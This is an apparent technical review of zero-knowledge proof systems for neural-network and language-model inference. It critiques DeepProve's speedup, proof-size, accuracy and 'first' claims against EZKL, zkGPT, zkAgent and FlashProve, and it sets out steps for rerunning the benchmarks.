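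DeepProve is missing from the report's main table because, according to the developers, it did not support complex architectures such as ResNet18 and MobileNetV2, two widely used image networks. EZKL proved both, but took nearly two hours for ResNet18 and four for MobileNetV2. A speedup can only be measured on models that both tools can run, so it doesn't show whether one tool supports fewer models.

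The developers had no reason to flatter DeepProve, so their statement that it beat EZKL is good evidence. Their comparisons between DeepProve and Bionetta need more caution because they have a commercial interest in the result. Bionetta requires public weights and builds them into the circuit as constants, so multiplying by them takes the prover almost no work. It therefore can't replace DeepProve for a company that wants to keep its model secret.

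### EZKL as a baseline

A large speedup over EZKL may mean that the new system is very fast or that EZKL is slow. *Bionetta* helps distinguish between the two because its table compares several tools on one machine. One of them, ddkang/zkml, uses Halo2 as EZKL does, but lays out its circuits differently. The times below are for proving.

| Model | EZKL | ddkang/zkml | zkCNN | EZKL time ÷ zkCNN time |
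|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network, 2 million parameters | 1,310 s | 1,100 s | 3.45 s | 380 |
| LeNet5 | 535 s | 185 s | 1.05 s | 510 |
| VGG11-mini | 2,650 s | 1,580 s | 4.10 s | 646 |

zkCNN, a system from 2021, was therefore already hundreds of times faster than EZKL, a larger speedup than either of DeepProve's launch claims. These ratios don't show that DeepProve is slower than zkCNN, because they come from different machines and models. But most of DeepProve's advantage over EZKL probably comes from using sum-check and GKR, as zkCNN does, to avoid proving every multiplication separately.

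The middle column supports this. On the dense network, replacing EZKL with the other Halo2 tool saves only a sixth of the time, while replacing that tool with zkCNN cuts the remaining time by a factor of about 320. The proof method may not account for the whole gap, because the tools also differ in their number formats and in how well their programmers optimised them, but a gap this wide is hard to explain by optimisation alone.

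Lagrange's 2025 figures don't show how much DeepProve improves on zkCNN, which is a more interesting question. The closest numbers come from separate tests. *Bionetta* reports 10 seconds for zkCNN on a dense network with 4.7 million parameters, and Noda reports 2.3 seconds for DeepProve on one with 4 million. The zkCNN test used a Xeon from 2012, so a newer machine could account for much or all of the difference.

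Some researchers had stopped using EZKL as a baseline by mid-2025. *ZKTorch* (2025), a paper on another general-purpose prover, compares its system with ddkang/zkml instead of EZKL because ddkang/zkml is faster. It reports 966 seconds for EZKL on a one-million-parameter nanoGPT, and 159 seconds per token for ddkang/zkml on GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. Going by the paper's operation counts, ddkang/zkml handled about seven times as many operations in a sixth of the time. *Bionetta* reports a smaller gap in same-machine tests, ranging from 1.2 times on the dense network to almost 13 times on MobileNetV2. EZKL was therefore a weak baseline for some CNNs, but it represented Halo2 tools fairly on dense networks.

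Baselines also go out of date. In February 2026, Benno and colleagues reported a nanoGPT proof in 14 seconds, 17x faster than EZKL's published 237 seconds. By May, they had improved their software and their code page listed 2.3 seconds, which makes the ratio about 104x, but the page still used EZKL's old published times. DeepProve's 2025 ratios also compare one version of each tool, and both tools may have changed since.

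EZKL was still a reasonable baseline, because it was the most mature open-source tool of its kind and ran networks that zkCNN could not. The speedup over EZKL is the right measure for a team already using EZKL, but it is much less useful for judging whether DeepProve was an advance in cryptography.

### What DeepProve gives up for speed

*Bionetta* reports that DeepProve's proofs were about 4,200 times the size of its own 0.88 kB proofs, or roughly 3.7 MB. This is a serious obstacle for a program on Ethereum. When DeepProve launched, Ethereum charged 16 units of "gas", its measure of computing cost, for each non-zero byte sent to a program, and a whole block could hold about 36 million units. The table applies that rate to the measured proof sizes. The DeepProve row uses the 4,200-fold ratio, which the paper doesn't tie to a particular model, and the other rows are for the dense network with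 two million parameters.

| Tool | Proof size | Gas for the proof's bytes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bionetta | 0.88 kB | 14,000 |
| ddkang/zkml | 5.05 kB | 81,000 |
| zkCNN | 23.25 kB | 372,000 |
| EZKL | 127 kB | 2.0 million |
| DeepProve | about 3,700 kB | 59 million |

A DeepProve proof of this size would have been too large to fit into a block, regardless of the computation the program needed to check it. Noda's post gives a proof size of tens of kilobytes, small enough to send to a blockchain, but that conflicts with both rounds of Rarimo's tests.

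Recursive wrapping is a way around this problem. The prover makes a second, much smaller proof that the large one passes verification, and sends only the small one to the blockchain. This takes extra time and memory, so a fair comparison for blockchain use would add the wrapping time to DeepProve's 1.24 or 2.3 seconds. Lagrange doesn't mention such a step when giving its ratios.

EZKL is not clearly better on proof size, though. Its proofs in *Bionetta*'s tests ranged from 127 to 478 kB, well above the 10 kB that the report treats as reasonable for Ethereum. Its proofs for transformers can be far larger. *NanoZK* (2026), a paper on proving language models layer by layer, found that EZKL's proofs grew past 14 MB for models with an internal width of 512.

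Sum-check itself doesn't require megabytes either, as zkCNN's proofs show. DeepProve's proof size probably depends more on how the 2025 version committed to values. Noda describes that version as hash-based, and hash-based commitments tend to produce large proofs because each opening must include many hashes.

DeepProve also loses accuracy. According to *Benchmarking Bionetta*, its standard 8-bit quantization meant that its outputs rarely matched those of the original model. The later report again found a significant error. Neither gives the size of the error or shows how often DeepProve picked a different class, which is what most users of an image classifier care about. The scores for "cat" and "dog" can both shift a little without changing which is higher.

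Low precision may also have contributed to the speedup. If Lagrange ran DeepProve at 8 bits and EZKL at a higher setting, EZKL was computing more precisely and needed larger lookup tables. A fair test would set both tools to reach the same accuracy and compare their times.

DeepProve's README now describes 12-bit quantization, which has 16 times as many levels as 8-bit, and reports GPT-2 outputs close to the original model's. This addresses much of the accuracy complaint for newer versions. But Rarimo warned in a blog post that using more bits made DeepProve's proofs larger, so the change may have worsened the size problem. The new README also omits the earlier comparison with EZKL, so the 2025 ratios have not been updated for the current code.

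DeepProve's speed is most valuable to someone who needs many proofs and has no blockchain fees to pay. Suppose a hospital wants proofs for 1,000 image classifications made with a network like the 264,000-parameter CNN. At the launch speeds, EZKL would take about 54 hours and DeepProve about 21 minutes. DeepProve's proofs, at 3.7 MB each, would take up 3.7 GB of disk space, which is very cheap. Even if the speedup on the hospital's own machine were 30x instead of 158x, the job would finish in under two hours.

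## How to check the language-model figures

DeepProve's language-model results come in two versions that differ by a factor of about three. One is in the abstract of Gailly and colleagues' paper, which they submitted to a public archive on 30 May 2026. The other is in the README for their code, which Lagrange released on 3 June.

| Measure | GPT-2, README | GPT-2, paper | Gemma 3, README | Gemma 3, paper |
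|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per minute | 67 | 174 | 27 | 86 |
| Time for 512 tokens | 7.6 min | 2.9 min at that rate | 19 min | 6.0 min at that rate |
| Verification | 1.3 s | 1 to 3.7 s for both models | 4.3 s | 1 to 3.7 s for both models |

The README's times come from a CPU server with 24 cores and 504 GB of memory. The proofs are 10.7 MiB for GPT-2 and 27 MiB for Gemma 3. The paper also reports 1,855 tokens per minute with the work spread over several machines, about 11 times its best single-machine rate. The abstract does not give the number of machines. If it took eleven or more, splitting the work shortened the wait but did not reduce the total machine time.

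Both models are small. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters. The README doesn't give Gemma 3's size, but Xia and colleagues identify it as the 270-million-parameter version, the smallest in a family that goes up to 27 billion. If proving time rose in proportion to parameters, proving 512 tokens with the largest Gemma 3 would take about 32 hours on the server described in the README. Two small models are a poor basis for extrapolation, so this estimate is only a reason to ask Lagrange to measure a larger one.

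### Why the two sets of results differ

Hardware explains some of the gap. According to Xia and colleagues, the paper's tests ran on two machines, one with an EPYC 9254 processor and one with a Ryzen 9, and the rates of 174 and 86 tokens per minute are peaks from the faster one. Their per-token times work out to about 128 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 64 for Gemma 3 on the slower machine. The EPYC 9254 has 24 cores, so it may well be the README's server too. If so, the choice of machine accounts for a factor of at most 1.4, while the full gap is 2.6 for GPT-2 and 3.2 for Gemma 3.

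Text length also affects the rate, because much of the work on the weights is the same for short and long texts. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026), an extended DeepProve took about 104 seconds for 16 tokens on GPT-2, or 9 tokens per minute. Lim and Yong's layer timings for GPT-2 imply that 16 times as many tokens took only 2.4 times as long. A text longer than the README's 512 tokens could therefore give a better rate.

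Length can't be the whole explanation either, because GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens. At 128 tokens per minute, 1,024 tokens would take 8.0 minutes, barely more than the README's 7.6 minutes for half as many. At 174 tokens per minute, they would take 5.9 minutes, less than the README's time for half as many.

The remaining possible causes are the code version and its settings. The README still has "link to be added" where the paper's address should go, so its text, and perhaps its timings, predate the paper's publication. This is a guess, and a rerun could settle it. Until then, a buyer should plan with the README's slower figures because they come with code anyone can download.

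### The speedup over zkGPT

According to the README, DeepProve is 10 to 30 times as fast as the previous state of the art. According to the paper, it is 20 to 60 times as fast. The README's example of that earlier work is zkGPT, which runs at about 0.05 tokens per second. Dividing DeepProve's speeds by this rate gives 22x for GPT-2 and 9x for Gemma 3 with the README's figures, and 58x and 29x with the paper's. The Gemma 3 ratios compare speeds on two different models, because Qu and colleagues' public code for zkGPT runs only GPT-2.

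Qu and colleagues report one GPT-2 proof in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core server, so the figure of 0.05 tokens per second counts each proof as one token. But a zkGPT proof covers a whole input. Solberg points out that Qu and colleagues don't state how many tokens the input had, and Xia and colleagues infer 32 from the size of the matrices. The zkGPT paper's time for ZKML, the prover behind the ddkang/zkml code, is consistent with that. ZKML took 4,026 seconds on the same task, which for 32 tokens is 126 seconds per token, fairly close to the 159 in *ZKTorch*.

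Gailly and colleagues defend the comparison by saying that a zkGPT proof covers a single token. Each pass through the model produces one new token, so a 50-token answer would need 50 zkGPT proofs, each covering a longer text, whereas DeepProve needs one proof. Wang and colleagues, whose zkAgent also proves whole transcripts, seem to count these repeated proofs in zkGPT's time. They report that zkAgent takes 0.40 seconds per token, a 767-fold speedup over zkGPT, which implies about 307 seconds per token for zkGPT.

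The choice of method changes the result enormously. This table applies all three to GPT-2.

| How to count zkGPT's cost | zkGPT, seconds per token | Speedup, README | Speedup, paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide one proof by its 32 input tokens | 0.68 | 0.8x | 2x |
| Count one proof as one token | 21.8 | 24x | 63x |
| Use the cost implied by Wang and colleagues, 512 tokens | 307 | 340x | 890x |

DeepProve is therefore at best twice as fast as zkGPT per token processed, and on the README's figures it is slower, despite having 24 cores instead of 16. The large ratios come from proving the whole answer at once. That is a saving for the customer, but it doesn't show that DeepProve's cryptography is 20 to 60 times faster. zkGPT could probably adopt the same method, although its developers would have to add proofs for the token embeddings and the choice of each token. The per-token row is also rough,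 because a 512-token text needs more attention work per token than a 32-token one but shares the work for the weights among more tokens. Running both programs on the same text would give a far better comparison.

zkAgent is a closer match because it also proves everything from embedding to decoding in one pass. Wang and colleagues' 0.40 seconds per token on GPT-2 comes to about 3.4 minutes for 512 tokens, with verification in 0.42 seconds. A later version of their abstract gives 0.30 seconds per token, according to Xia and colleagues. DeepProve takes 0.89 seconds per token in the README and 0.34 to 0.47 in the paper. The processors differ, so this doesn't establish which is faster, but DeepProve has no 20-fold lead over this rival.

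DeepProve's rate includes prompt tokens. The README's figure of 67 tokens per minute is the full sequence length, 512 tokens, divided by 7.6 minutes. If 412 of those tokens were the customer's prompt, the system would be proving new text at only 13 tokens per minute. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026), which builds a mining scheme on DeepProve, uses separate variables for input and output tokens in its cost formula. Lagrange should also report the two counts separately.

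### The press release of June 2026

In its announcement of the open-source release, Lagrange Labs says anyone can verify proofs "in milliseconds, on-chain if desired". But the README and the paper both report verification times in seconds for language models. These proofs also wouldn't fit in an Ethereum block without recursive wrapping, because the GPT-2 proof is about three times the size of DeepProve's 2025 proofs, which were already too large.

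The release also puts "671× faster verification" in the same sentence as a 60-fold speedup for language-model proofs. The 671× figure dates from May 2025, before DeepProve had proved any language model. Qu and colleagues measured verification of a GPT-2 proof at 0.35 seconds for zkGPT and 12.1 seconds for ZKML. DeepProve takes 1.3 seconds, which is slower than zkGPT and 9 times faster than ZKML. Adding up the checks for hundreds of separate zkGPT proofs, as Wang and colleagues do to reach 4,361 seconds, can give a ratio above 671, but Lagrange Labs doesn't say it did this.

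Lagrange's claim that DeepProve was "first" is plausible only for proofs of a complete generated answer. ZKML proved a GPT-2 inference in 2024, in just over an hour on Qu and colleagues' server. In July 2025, a month before Lagrange's first GPT-2 proof, *ZKTorch* reported end-to-end proofs for every model in a standard industry test suite. Polyhedra's *Data-protective Proofs for Next-Generation AI* describes proving several Gemma 3 tokens in one batch with a rival tool, but this vendor page is undated, so it doesn't establish who was earlier.

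The release's 12 million proofs are weak evidence about any of this. Lagrange Labs gives its total as "more than 3 million" verified inferences, and a public game called Turing Roulette produced 3.7 million, so the game may account for nearly all of them. The release doesn't name the game's model or give the length of a typical answer.

### What 99.6% similarity means

The README reports a cosine similarity of at least 99.6% between GPT-2's quantized and floating-point outputs. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

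cos(*u*, *v*) = Σ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / (√Σ *u*ᵢ² · √Σ *v*ᵢ²)

A high similarity is reassuring, but the two models may still write different text. Suppose the original model scores two candidate tokens 10.0 and 9.9, and the quantized model scores them 9.9 and 10.0. The similarity is 99.995%, yet the models choose different tokens, and the rest of their text may differ as well.

Adding a constant to all the scores can also inflate the figure. The pairs (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a similarity of 60%. Adding 100 to every score raises it to 99.98%, although softmax gives the same probabilities as before. The README doesn't specify whether it compares final scores or some other output, so the size of this effect is unknown.

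Qu and colleagues used a more informative test for zkGPT: perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. They found that 16-bit quantization raised it from 29.3 to 29.5 on one standard text set and by at most 0.4 on two others. Counting how often quantization changes the top token would be even better for DeepProve, since it proves greedy decoding.

The README has no accuracy figure for Gemma 3, and the GPT-2 result may not apply to it. Yoon and colleagues simulated integer arithmetic in nine language models and found that rounding the values passed between layers did more damage than rounding the weights. In several large models the worst step was the inverse square root in RMS normalization, which Gemma 3 uses and GPT-2 doesn't. More precise lookup tables for that step restored quality to nearly the original level. Yupeng Zhang, one of the three researchers, also co-wrote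 the DeepProve paper, so Lagrange should be aware of the problem.

### Rerunning the benchmark

The code includes a benchmark called `bench-llm`, with a tutorial in the `zkml` folder's README. Someone with a large server can use it to answer most of the questions above.

1. Start with GPT-2 at 512 tokens on a 24-core CPU server, with GPU acceleration off. A result near 7.6 minutes would confirm the README, and one between 3 and 4 minutes would support the paper.
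2. Record the code revision, processor, peak memory, quantization settings, proof size and whether masking is on. Time setup, inference, proving and verification separately. Note the number of threads the program actually uses, too. Lim and Yong requested 30 on their modified copy and the sum-check code reduced this to 16, so extra cores may sit idle.
3. Repeat each run at least five times and report the spread. Most of Lim and Yong's timings are single observations.
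4. Vary the total length, for example 32, 128, 512 and 1,024 tokens. Then hold it at 512 and change the split between prompt and answer. Proving time should hardly move, which would confirm that the rate counts both.
5. Run zkGPT on the same machine. Its code is public, and Qu and colleagues recommend 16 cores and at least 200 GB of memory. Give both programs a 32-token input first, because that is probably the length behind the 21.8 seconds.
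6. Compare the quantized model's top token with the floating-point model's at every position, on ordinary text from the intended use. Do this for Gemma 3 as well as GPT-2.

A tampering test should begin with an untouched proof, which the verifier must accept. The tester then runs three separate trials, changing one output token in the first, one prompt token in the second and one byte of the proof in the third. The verifier must reject all three. The verifier should run on a second machine that has no copy of the weights.

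Rejecting an edited proof is a fairly easy test for the verifier. A harder test is to change a weight inside the prover after it has committed to the model's weights, then have it generate a new proof from the altered model. The verifier should reject this proof even if the model's answer stays the same, because the proof does not match the committed weights. Passing these tests would rule out crude failures but not a subtle flaw, such as one in the error bound for normalization.

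### How DeepProve compares with FlashProve

Anthropic's FlashProve reaches 110 tokens per second on one H100, or 6,600 per minute, while DeepProve reaches 67 or 174 per minute on GPT-2. FlashProve also ran on a far larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token, 137 times as many as GPT-2 has in total.

FlashProve's 110 tokens per second is a rate for batches. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives 221 to 226 seconds for a batch of 24 requests. At 1,024 tokens each, the batch has 24,576 tokens, or about 110 per second, so FlashProve's rate appears to include prompt tokens, as DeepProve's does. A single request runs at 17.41 tokens per second and takes about a minute.

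Solberg adjusts for model size by dividing proving time by the number of tokens and by the number of active parameters. FlashProve takes 0.56 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per token per active parameter. The same calculation for DeepProve on GPT-2 gives about 7,200 picoseconds using the README's figures and 2,800 using the paper's, so FlashProve is at least 5,000 times faster by this measure.

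But this measure makes provers look slower on small models. On one A100 graphics processor, zkLLM, another language-model prover, scores 30.2 picoseconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. In Qu and colleagues' tests, it took 15.8 seconds on GPT-2, which works out at about 4,000 picoseconds if the input had 32 tokens, over 100 times worse. DeepProve's timings also come from CPUs. Its README lists GPU support but gives no GPU results. FlashProve is almost certainly much faster than DeepProve on large models, but nobody can reliably say how much faster until Lagrange publishes a DeepProve result for a large model. Razzaq reports that FlashProve is "orders of magnitude faster" than earlier open-source systems on Maverick, but gives no figure for DeepProve.

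Like FlashProve, Attestable's GPU system is fast. In a blog post that Xia and colleagues list, the company reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, without batching.

DeepProve verifies proofs faster, taking 1.3 seconds for GPT-2 and 4.3 seconds for Gemma 3, while FlashProve takes 17 seconds on 24 threads. Their proof sizes are closer, at about 22 kB per token for DeepProve's GPT-2 proof and about 18 kB per token for FlashProve's (18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens). FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, and Lagrange says DeepProve has also reached that length with GPT-2.

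Pogorelec reports that even with FlashProve, proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the same model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. A provider that proved every answer would need dozens of extra GPUs for each one that serves customers. Proving a random 1% of answers would add 72% to 94% to its GPU time.
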